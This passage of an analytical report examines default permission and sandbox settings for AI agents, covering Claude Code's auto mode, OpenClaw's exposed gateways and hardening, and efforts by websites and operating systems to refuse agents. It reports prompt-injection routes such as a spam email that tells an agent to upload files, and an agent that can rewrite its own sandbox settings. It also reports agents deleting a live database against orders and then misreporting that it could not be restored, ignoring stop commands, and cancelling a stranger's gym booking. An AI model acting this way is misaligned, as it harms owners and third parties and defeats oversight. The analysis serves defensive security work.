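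That second possibility is the experiment's main weakness. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose customer database is at risk might read more carefully. The results also don't include how often the model blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier rate of 0.4% makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the model's score, but that rate came from Anthropic employees' work and an older version of the reviewer.

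The experiment also had no group working in a sandbox with the network off, and no group that received only a few prompts about serious risks. It compared automated review with people approving prompts out of habit, which is a low standard.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

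These percentages cover only the sessions that the safety system flagged. Suppose it flags 1% of 10,000 manual sessions and 3% of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, which would reverse the result. Users also chose whether to use auto mode at that time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

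### Independent studies of permission decisions

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Some of the gap from the testers' 13.6% may exist because developers have their own files at stake, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are.

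In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. The 21% is more worrying, because approving a harmless web request without much thought is reasonable.

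Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap small enough to be chance). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much people used agents. Heavy users may still hear about more problems and click through more prompts, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, but it does suggest that warnings alone won't solve the problem.

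People do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of these. In the coding experiment, by contrast, each session contained only one planted dangerous command, and the testers had to understand what it would do.

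A second group in Yan's study saw only the actions that a model flagged for review. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, and people blocked them 53.9% of the time. Yan did not test whether the difference from the first group was statistically significant. If the model had blocked the flagged actions itself, as Claude Code's reviewer does, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required.

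A third group wrote its own rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. Most of the rules were set to "ask", and when the agent asked, these users approved two thirds of the excessive actions.

### A safer default, or a looser one with a better filter

The argument that auto mode is safer starts from how people actually used approval prompts. Auto mode is a clear improvement for a developer who has allowed every Python command, because it suspends such broad rules and reviews those commands. It would also remain safer if agents did somewhat more. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the reviewing model let through 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before auto mode let through as many as people did.

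But the new default mostly doesn't reach the people who need it most, those who have set Claude Code to bypass all checks. They keep that setting, though they may get a one-time offer to switch. The change mainly affects people who never chose a mode, including those who were reading every prompt. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a careful reviewer, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

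Auto mode is also more permissive. With prompts, the agent could do little more than read until someone approved an action. In auto mode, it can do most things unless the reviewing model blocks them. If the sandbox is off, a command the model wrongly allows can access everything the developer can.

An automated reviewer's mistakes can also affect many people at once. If one developer overlooks a bad command, only that developer's work is at risk, but an attacker who finds something the reviewer consistently misses can use it against every user. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with simulated attacks, and Anthropic reduced the reviewer's miss rate from 12% to 7% in response. Anthropic can also change what the reviewer allows without changing the default mode. An early version blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch. By November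 the reviewer normally allowed this, although Anthropic had made other rules stricter.

On this evidence, auto mode is probably safer than the prompts for a typical user, but it may not be the safest default Anthropic could have chosen. Claude Code can combine automated review with the sandbox, so that a mistake by the reviewing model does less damage. Many developers would probably accept the sandbox's limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers involved firm limits, visible actions or changes that people could undo. Turning on the sandbox by default would require more setup and block some tasks, and nobody has measured whether the extra protection would be worth it.

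## What incidents have changed in agent defaults so far

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default after studying its own users. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, changed several defaults in 2026 under much greater public pressure, as security companies counted exposed copies and outsiders filed more than a thousand reports of flaws. OpenClaw is therefore the best test so far of whether pressure from incidents, which helped get MongoDB's defaults changed to keep strangers out, also works on agents. The pressure mostly changed settings that could be made safer without interfering with ordinary tasks. By default, the agent can still run commands on its owner's computer without asking.

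### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, launched OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. An owner installs it on a computer or a rented server, connects it to a language model and sends it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists abilities that include browsing, shopping, reading and writing files, and sending email.

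Its central program, the gateway, passes each message to the model and runs the actions the model chooses. The owner manages the gateway through a web page (the control page). If the owner writes "move my dentist appointment to Friday", the agent might open a browser, sign in to the dentist's website and email a confirmation. Anyone else who gains control of the gateway can use the same accounts and files.

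Owners can also install skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, and plugins, which are code that extends OpenClaw itself. Many of these add-ons come from strangers through ClawHub, the project's marketplace.

### January to April 2026

- 25 January: A researcher found hundreds of control pages open to the internet. MITRE (2026), a US research organization, lists this as a case in which outsiders could get credentials and run commands.
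- 29 January: The developers released a version that required a login, according to HackingPassion. It also fixed three serious flaws.
- 31 January: The scanning company Censys counted 21,639 exposed copies, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.
- 3 February: Researchers disclosed one of the fixed flaws, which let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a link.
- 9 to 12 February: SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security, reported about 40,000 exposed copies and then more than 135,000.
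- 30 April: GitHub listed 1,309 security advisories about OpenClaw since 10 January, about 12 a day.

Add-ons, called skills, were a problem too. MITRE investigated a poisoned skill, and the United Nations University reports that 12% of the community skills on ClawHub in early 2026 contained malicious code.

The number of advisories depends on how much attention a project gets as well as how dangerous it is, because anyone can file one. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had published 535 advisories and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. AISLE, a security company, found 15 of the first 73 disclosed flaws with an AI analyzer. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 advisories by the kind of trust violated and the part of the program affected, such as the gateway, the sandbox, the add-ons or the rules for running commands.

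### Why the counts of exposed copies differ

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 copies of OpenClaw by searching for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the program's two earlier names. This search finds every control page that a stranger can open, including those that then require a token, a password-like key. Most of them did require one, so the count is not comparable with the 52,000 MongoDB servers of January 2017, which let anyone in.

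Later counts used other methods. Cruz counted the copies that the company Bitsight observed over 13 days in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* and HEAL Security each repeat a different total from SecurityScorecard, and Constantinescu (2026) gives a third in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. longform.social reports a newer figure from Censys.

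| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 control pages |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 copies |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 42,900 addresses |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 copies |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 copies |

Constantinescu describes the 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. SecurityScorecard updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), so articles written hours apart could quote different totals, but new installations can hardly explain a tripling that fast. More likely, the company widened its search or added up copies it had seen at different times. The second method can count the same machine more than once, as happened with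 Mirai.

The number of exposed copies of OpenClaw probably grew between January and the end of March, since many more people were using it by then. Censys counted 63,070 at the end of March, almost three times its January count, though it may have changed its method in between. Longform.social concludes that exposure fell by about 53% from February, but it compares Censys's March count with another company's February count of 135,000, which used a different method.

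The number of copies an attacker could take over is a better measure of danger. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% as vulnerable, which matches the 15,200 out of 42,900 in HEAL Security's article. Many of these probably ran old versions, since Techzine reported that most of the copies found predated the fixes of 29 January.

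### Did it listen on every network?

HEAL Security blames the exposure on a default that accepted connections on every network address. But Censys wrote on 31 January that OpenClaw listened only on its own machine by default, and the project's security policy from February gives the same default.

A November version of OpenClaw's *Security* describes loopback binding on ordinary computers and an exposed setting in container images. The claim about every network was therefore probably wrong for most people who installed OpenClaw on a laptop, but it was right for people who used the container images if those already had the exposed setting in February. Container images had exposed MongoDB and Redis in the same way.

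Hosting companies can change the setting as well. E2B's *Quick start* tells developers how to run OpenClaw on the company's machines. Its example opens the gateway to the network, requires a token and turns off OpenClaw's check on which device is connecting. If the developer hasn't supplied a token, the example uses "my-gateway-token", a shared default password that anyone can read in the instructions. However, the example machine is set to run for only an hour.

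Other owners exposed their gateways themselves. At least 30% of the copies Censys found appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud service, and the owner of a rented server has to reach it over a network. OpenClaw's documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel, but setting one up takes more work than opening a port.

Loopback binding did not stop the one-click attack because the attacker connected through the owner's browser, which was already on the same machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that the control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the owner's saved token to that address. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway, switch off its safety controls and run commands. The patch fixed this software flaw without changing who could connect by default.

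### Defaults that became stricter

| Default | Stricter setting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the gateway | Requires a login | January |
| Browser in the agent's sandbox | Keeps its own built-in sandbox on | February |
| Plugin installation | Stops if a scan finds dangerous code or fails | March |
| Some connections from the same machine | Require a token | March |
| Commands on the owner's other devices | Off until the owner approves them separately | March |
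| Agent's changes to its own security settings | Blocked for many more settings | April |
| New installation open to the network without a login | Setup stops | August |

The login requirement is the clearest effect of an incident. It came four days after the report of exposed control pages, whereas MongoDB's developers took nearly six years to finish changing their default. Owners can still turn authentication off, according to the project's OpenClaw security guide from May, so HackingPassion overstated the change when it wrote that running OpenClaw without a password was no longer possible. In version 2.0, released in August, setup also stops network installations that would have no authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

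OpenClaw (2026) listed the March changes in the release notes for version 2026.3.31. Before that release, the gateway could trust a program on the same machine without a token. This is dangerous if the machine also runs a proxy that forwards outside traffic, because that traffic appears local, as it did to the mail servers behind firewalls.

The new rule for plugins is a fail-safe default. If the scan can't finish, OpenClaw refuses the plugin unless the owner uses an override with "dangerously" in its name. The developers later relaxed the rule by having the scan skip test files, which had caused it to block legitimate plugins, according to another set of OpenClaw release notes. A scan for dangerous code offers less protection against skills, because a skill can tell the agent in ordinary English to do something harmful.

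The February and April changes started as reports of flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25421 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes how the browser started with its own sandbox switched off. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* explains that an agent under prompt injection could have rewritten the settings for its sandbox, plugins and login. Because the agent could have removed its own limits this way, stricter defaults would have been of little use while the flaw remained.

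### Defaults that stayed permissive or became looser

A September version of OpenClaw's *Security trust model* confirms that the agent can run commands on its owner's computer without approval, and calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself." The sandbox is also off by default, and TechSpot reported that this was still true of version 2.0. OpenClaw's defaults therefore include neither the sandbox that Codex turns on nor the automated review that Claude Code uses.

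ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarizes a test of a later version on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's own audit command rated the combination of a small model, web access and no sandbox as critical, so the developers' tool can warn about a setup that keeps their default.

In March, OpenClaw's developers tried a much stricter default, under which new installations started with the messaging tools but without the broad tools for files and commands (OpenClaw, *feat(onboarding)!: default tools profile to messaging*). CoClaw (2026) wrote that the agent no longer felt like an operator. CoClaw's *OpenClaw Not Using Tools After the Update* describes a common complaint from users that it "only chats, doesn't act". Within about a week, the developers restored the file and command tools for new installations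 (OpenClaw, *fix*).

The strict default drew complaints at once, as one would expect from the payroll example. The developers also reversed a smaller restriction. In February they had blocked the agent's scheduled check-ins from sending direct messages, but a later OpenClaw release allowed this again.

In September one default became looser. If an owner runs several agents on one gateway and hasn't restricted them, agents with the right tools can now read and search each other's conversations. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) warns that these may include other users' conversations and tells owners to review the setting before upgrading.

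Owners who had left that setting alone received the looser value when they upgraded. Version 2.0 added a protection that let owners choose how much each session could do, from read-only to full access, but OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) explains that existing sessions without a chosen mode kept their old permissions. A practical reason for treating the two changes differently is that new limits can break a working setup and new access usually doesn't. But if developers always do this, old installations get the looser defaults and miss the stricter ones.

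### The developers' reasons

OpenClaw's developers assume that each gateway belongs to one owner or to a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its access, so people who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. On this view, owners would mostly use approval prompts to confirm what they had just requested, and agents with the same owner have little reason to hide their conversations from one another.

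The argument is reasonable for a person who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer and is the only one who messages it. It is weaker once the agent reads email or web pages, because strangers write those. If a spam email contains instructions to upload a folder and the agent follows them, no approval rule or sandbox stops the upload under the default settings. Under the trust model, owners should assume that someone can manipulate the AI model and should limit the damage in advance, but the default settings do not limit it.

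The same document lists prompt injection among the reports that maintainers usually close without action, unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. The maintainers need some rule like this. Steinberger complained of reports that amounted to "the agent runs commands". But under this rule the spam email attack wouldn't count as a vulnerability, because the default setup has no barrier for the attack to get past. Advisories can therefore press the developers to repair existing barriers, but they put hardly any pressure on them to turn barriers on by default.

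Another reason is flexibility. The OpenClaw policy says that it does not forbid risky setups and that the audit command flags them. This helps owners who run the command. Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such an agent both more interesting and more dangerous.

Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He wrote that the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and left out the sandbox, then presented the results as if this were the default setup. His criticism about the guardrails is fair, but the other two are less so, because new installations in February did come with broad tool access and no sandbox.

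### Replit's database and Summer Yue's email

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts its customers' programs. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored.

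Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized within days and announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. With the databases separated, an agent that deletes the wrong table during development destroys only test data. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separating the databases matters more because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, as Lemkin's ban did. It also causes little inconvenience to developers, who seldom need live customer data to build a new feature.

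The other loss involved OpenClaw. According to BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, Summer Yue, an AI security expert at Meta, connected the agent to a work mailbox in early 2026, and it deleted hundreds of emails and ignored three commands to stop.

A test version of OpenClaw from late February recognized many more ways of telling the agent to stop, including "please stop", "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and equivalents in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, so the connection is uncertain. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my email" may not work. The change makes it easier to interrupt an agent that someone is watching, but it doesn't make the agent ask before it deletes anything.

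### Why some defaults changed and others did not

Incidents have changed both the defaults that keep strangers out and those that limit what the agent itself can do. Most of OpenClaw's changes were meant to keep strangers out, but its developers also stopped the agent from changing many of its own security settings. Replit restricted what its agent could reach.

Ordinary tasks rarely need the access that developers removed in these changes. An owner enters a token once and can then use the agent as before. An agent can build a website without touching live customer records and book a flight without editing its own login settings. But it can't repair a program without access to files and commands, so the strict March default lasted only days. These changes seem to depend more on how much the safe setting inconveniences most users than on the number or severity of the incidents.

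It also matters whether people can trace the harm to a setting. Censys could count exposed control pages from outside and publish the number, and the fix was obvious. When an agent deletes someone's email, people can blame the model, the request or the missing approval prompt. No scan shows how many agents run commands without approval, so there is no comparable number to embarrass the developers.

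Incidents may not be the only cause even of the stricter settings. Companies had begun to run OpenClaw in production, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent were helping to secure it. Steinberger says most of the hardening addresses risks from shared use that most owners never face. Business customers might have demanded the March and August changes even without any incidents. The January login requirement is harder to explain by customer demand, because it came so soon after the exposed pages.

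OpenClaw's developers feel even less pressure when the harm falls on someone who doesn't use the program. In August an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book him into a gym class. According to the agent's message, quoted by Willison (2026) in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*, it found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth place to third. That person had probably never heard of OpenClaw. The gym could have prevented the cancellation with an ordinary check on its website.

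## Refusal by websites, model providers and operating systems

A gym that kept losing bookings to other people's agents could refuse all requests from them, as mail server owners refused mail from open relays. Anyone could check whether a relay was open by sending it a test message, but a website has no similar test for an agent. A request to cancel a booking or add a stroller to a shopping basket doesn't show whether the agent works in a sandbox and asks its owner first, or can do anything on the owner's computer.

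The closest equivalent to a relay test would be for the website to hide a harmless instruction in a page, such as "open this link before you continue", and see which agents open the link. This would identify agents that follow instructions from strangers, but an agent that ignores one instruction might later follow another that is worded differently. The test also wouldn't show which files an agent can read or whose approval it needs.

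### Signed agent identities

Many websites recognize bots by their network address or by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program gives its name. Anyone can copy that text, and many unrelated programs can share one cloud provider's addresses. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, adds a signature that nobody can forge without a secret key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

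1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes the web address. The signature covers at least the website's name, that address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can allow, limit or block that operator's address.

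| What a website might want to know | Does a valid signature show it? |
|---|---|
| Is this the operator that visited last week? | Yes, if the web address is the same |
| Is a well-known company behind the agent? | Only if the address is known to be the company's |
| Did the user ask for this action? | No |
| Does the agent ask before it buys something? | No |
| Can the agent read the user's other files? | No |

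If a signature covers only the minimum, someone who copies a signed request can reuse its signature for any other request to the same website until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an agent's operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. A maker could add that its agent asks before every purchase, but the website would have to trust the claim. Users can also turn off the approval prompts, and their agents could carry the same signature as the agents of users who kept them. A company that runs the agent on its own servers could make a more reliable promise, because it controls the settings.

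In October 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, approved a working group on how bots authenticate themselves to websites. The group's page, *Web Bot Auth*, gives April 2026 as the target for the standard, but the standard was still a draft in September. Nati Elimelech's blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI already uses the method to sign requests from its browsing agent Operator, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Vercel, which handle traffic for many websites, check signatures. A small shop that uses one of these companies can therefore leave the checking to it.

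Mail blocklists worked because one operator's finding protected thousands of others. The IETF group's charter excludes tracking the reputation of bots, and the draft gives website operators no way to share their assessments of an agent with each other. A network company could keep its own list for all its customers. It would then have much of the power that the mail blocklists had, but there would be no simple test that an agent could pass to get off the list.

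### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has gone further than most websites in trying to refuse agents. Its main opponent is Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for the user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts the dispute according to Amazon's complaint. In November 2024, Amazon objected to an earlier Perplexity shopping feature, and Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in its store. Amazon says it blocked the agent and Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

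In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, to identify the agent, and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a useful precedent for Amazon, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court let a website cut off a company to which users had willingly given their passwords. In March 2026 a district judge called the case close but ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out. The appeals court put that order on hold, then overturned the order on 4 August.

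Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon.
2. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
4. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. That means a person or a company, and the agent is only a tool.
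5. So the user accesses Amazon, with the agent's help, and Perplexity doesn't.

Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon had to argue mostly from what might go wrong, whereas the operator of a mail blocklist could produce a message that a server had relayed.

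The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that an agent whose maker's servers contact the website directly might be treated differently. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to run agents in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email and a bank. A remote browser, like the one in ChatGPT's agent mode, keeps the agent off the user's computer but is legally riskier.

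Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of agents (MLex, 2026). This is partly right, since a gym can check who is cancelling a booking, but the gym can't stop the same agent from leaking its owner's files somewhere else. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

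Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim can succeed even when a claim under hacking law fails. Ropes & Gray recall that hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn profiles, won its appeal under the hacking law but later lost on contract. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

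### What Amazon's refusal asks for

Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's terms. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

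The message, like a bounced email, reaches the person using the product, who may complain to the product's maker. But most of Amazon's objections to Muse don't concern its permissions. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, copies account data and skips the personalized parts of the store. Its only complaint that is clearly about limiting the agent's authority is that Muse appears to store customers' login details, and Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Meta could end the dispute by keeping Muse off Amazon, without changing Muse's access anywhere else.

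Perplexity objects that Amazon wants to stifle a competitor. It told the appeals court that Amazon was protecting its own AI tools and wanted to "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) also describes an industry fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Perplexity's suspicion is reasonable, since Amazon launched its own agents in 2025.

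Amazon's security complaints may be valid even if it also has a commercial motive. It compares itself to a restaurant deciding whether a delivery app may take orders for it, a decision that needs no safety reason. But if Amazon is blocking agents to make them safer, it should be able to do as the relay blocklists did and publish a condition for ending the block, which would apply to every agent, including Amazon's own. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, but claims the right to refuse even those that do.

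*Dangerously Skip Permissions*, an essay from Asimov's Addendum, proposes that publishers instead send their content directly to agents through protocols such as MCP, without the comments and advertisements in which strangers can hide instructions. The essay compares this to HTTPS, which guarantees that a page arrived unaltered but not that its content is trustworthy. It notes that the proposal doesn't cover email or software downloads.

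A separate entrance for agents would also let a website set limits itself. A gym could give each member's agent a key that lets it book classes and cancel only that member's bookings. The gym could then protect its bookings without knowing how each agent was set up.

### Model providers

A model provider can see more about an agent than a website operator can. With each request, the agent framework normally sends the provider the conversation, the results of earlier actions and a list of the tools the model may use. The provider can therefore see that an agent has a tool for running shell commands, but usually not whether the framework runs those commands in a sandbox or asks the owner to approve them first.

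Model providers' rules have mostly been about what people use models for. In late 2025 the usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called for human involvement in some high-stakes decisions, such as those about jobs or finance. None of the three policies required a sandbox or approval prompts for a personal agent that runs commands on its owner's computer.

A model provider can still refuse an outside framework. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked coding tools that had posed as Claude Code to use its flat-rate subscriptions. Its staff said that such tools broke its terms and produced unusual traffic that made users' problems hard to diagnose. Developers could still use the same models by paying for each request, whatever their tool's defaults were, so the block put no pressure on anyone to restrict an agent.

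A provider could use this power for safety by testing popular frameworks and letting its subscriptions work only with those that turn on a sandbox by default. It would need a reliable way to recognize each framework, because an unsafe one could pose as a safe one, as the coding tools did. It would also lose money, because agents make many requests and a refused owner can often switch to a rival's model by changing one setting. Unlike a mail server's owner who refuses spam, the provider would be turning away paying customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell agents that compete with the outside frameworks, so developers would be as suspicious of their rules as Perplexity is of Amazon's.

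### Operating systems and browsers

An operating system can enforce its own limits without checking an agent's settings. If Windows blocks access to a file, the agent can't open it, even if the agent's maker was careless or a hidden instruction has misled the model.

In November 2025, Microsoft began testing a way to limit agents' access to files in Windows 11. In the "agent workspace", an agent runs in a separate session under its own standard account, so Windows can control which of the user's folders the agent can open. The test version was off until an administrator turned it on. It covered only agents built to use it, so a coding agent started in a terminal normally kept all the developer's rights.

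macOS requires the user's permission before a program can open the Documents folder, but when an agent runs in a terminal, macOS gives that permission to the terminal program. A developer who once allowed the terminal to read the folder has in effect given every agent started there the same access. Android blocks an agent app from other apps' storage, but if the user grants it the accessibility permission, which is meant for tools that help people with disabilities, it can read the screen and press buttons in those apps.

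Browsers can set similar limits. Google's design for Chrome's built-in agent, published in December 2025, restricts the agent to websites related to its task and requires it to ask the user before completing a purchase. Google made these rules for its own agent, though, and Perplexity decides what the agent in its Comet browser may do.

App stores have less power over agents than over phone apps. They could require a sandbox before listing an agent, but developers often install coding agents from the command line instead.

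The main obstacle is still that stricter defaults would break existing programs, which is why desktop file access stayed permissive. If Windows put every agent in a separate account, many coding agents would lose access to the tools and login details that developers have set up in their own accounts. Microsoft could first check which programs would keep working, as it now does with drivers, and begin with agents that need only one folder.

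### Tool directories and NemoClaw

Directories of MCP servers could refuse to list a server that anyone can use without credentials. A directory can check this itself by connecting without credentials and trying to use a tool. Operators of servers with only public data could declare that and leave them open. A server can change after it is listed, so the directory would have to repeat the check.

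The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove that they control the account or domain in their server's name. Like a signed agent identity, this shows where a tool came from but not whether strangers can use it. A stricter rule would put pressure on publishers who want their servers found, but not on the owners of forgotten test servers, which make up most of the open ones. The groups that maintain protocols could make authentication compulsory, but they need directories or agent frameworks to reject servers without it.

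People outside a project can also add limits to an existing agent. NVIDIA's NemoClaw does this for OpenClaw, as described in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant* (2026). It runs the agent in a sandbox, with a policy file that lists which files and network addresses the agent may use. If the agent tries to reach any other address, NemoClaw stops the request and asks the owner. An approval lasts for the session, and a permanent change means editing the policy file. During setup the owner chooses one of three levels:

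- Restricted gives minimal access.
- Balanced, the default, also allows several sources of software and models, and a search service.
- Open adds services such as Slack, Jira and Outlook.

NemoClaw repackages OpenClaw with stricter defaults than the developers chose, whereas container images of MongoDB and Redis loosened the developers' defaults. It still permits connections to GitHub and ClawHub, so a hijacked agent with the right login could send stolen files to GitHub, and an owner could install a malicious skill from ClawHub. Requests to approve new addresses may also cause approval fatigue. Most importantly, NemoClaw protects only owners who choose it, and people who keep OpenClaw's ordinary setup may never hear of it.

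### The five conditions for each refuser

| Condition | Websites | Model providers | Operating systems | Tool directories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm reaches a responder | Yes, if the agent misuses the site | Seldom | Partly, through complaints | Partly, through complaints |
| Low cost to users | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Low on phones, high on desktops | Low |
| Few in control | No | Yes, apart from open models | Yes | Mostly |
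| Testable | Not from outside | Partly | Yes, for files and networks | Yes, for logins |
| Old copies replaced | Not needed, as a block affects them too | Not needed, as a block affects them too | Through updates | Only for listed tools |

Operating systems look strongest on control and testing, but narrowing desktop access would disrupt the most work. Directories could act more easily, but they would fix only tools that strangers can use, not what an agent does with its owner's authority. Websites and model providers can refuse old copies immediately, but they have no way to see the setting they would want to change.

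### Small projects and local models

Refusal could shut out small and open-source projects. Signing requires only a web address and a key, and the draft doesn't require websites and agents to have a prior relationship. But a website that admits only agents it already knows will turn away every new one. Some participants in the early standards discussions worried that this would push people toward a few large companies that vouch for traffic.

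A signature also can't reliably show that a request came from a particular open-source agent. If OpenClaw's developers put one private key in the program, anyone who downloaded it could copy the key and sign anything. So each owner would need a separate key, which would identify the owner and not the software. A website could then block one badly behaved owner but couldn't recognize everyone who runs OpenClaw with its default settings.

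*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets websites admit wanted bots and limit their requests without linking a request to a particular sender. This could protect the privacy of people who run their own agents. Neither this system nor a signature that names the sender would show a website whether an agent has a sandbox.

No model provider can refuse a person who runs an open model on their own computer. This limits what providers could achieve by refusing, but refusal would still have some effect, because many owners would rather pay for a hosted model than set up and run one themselves. An agent with a local model still depends on an operating system to open files and on websites to complete bookings. Its owner may be able to remove the operating system's limits, but would have to do so deliberately.

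## Security rules that could reach agent software

An inspector can install an agent and check whether it runs in a sandbox, which a website the agent visits can't do. Britain and California already have laws about the passwords on connected devices. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is much broader. It covers most software and hardware that can connect to a network, including many AI agents, and its rule on defaults takes effect on 11 December 2027.

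### A secure default, as the manufacturer assesses it

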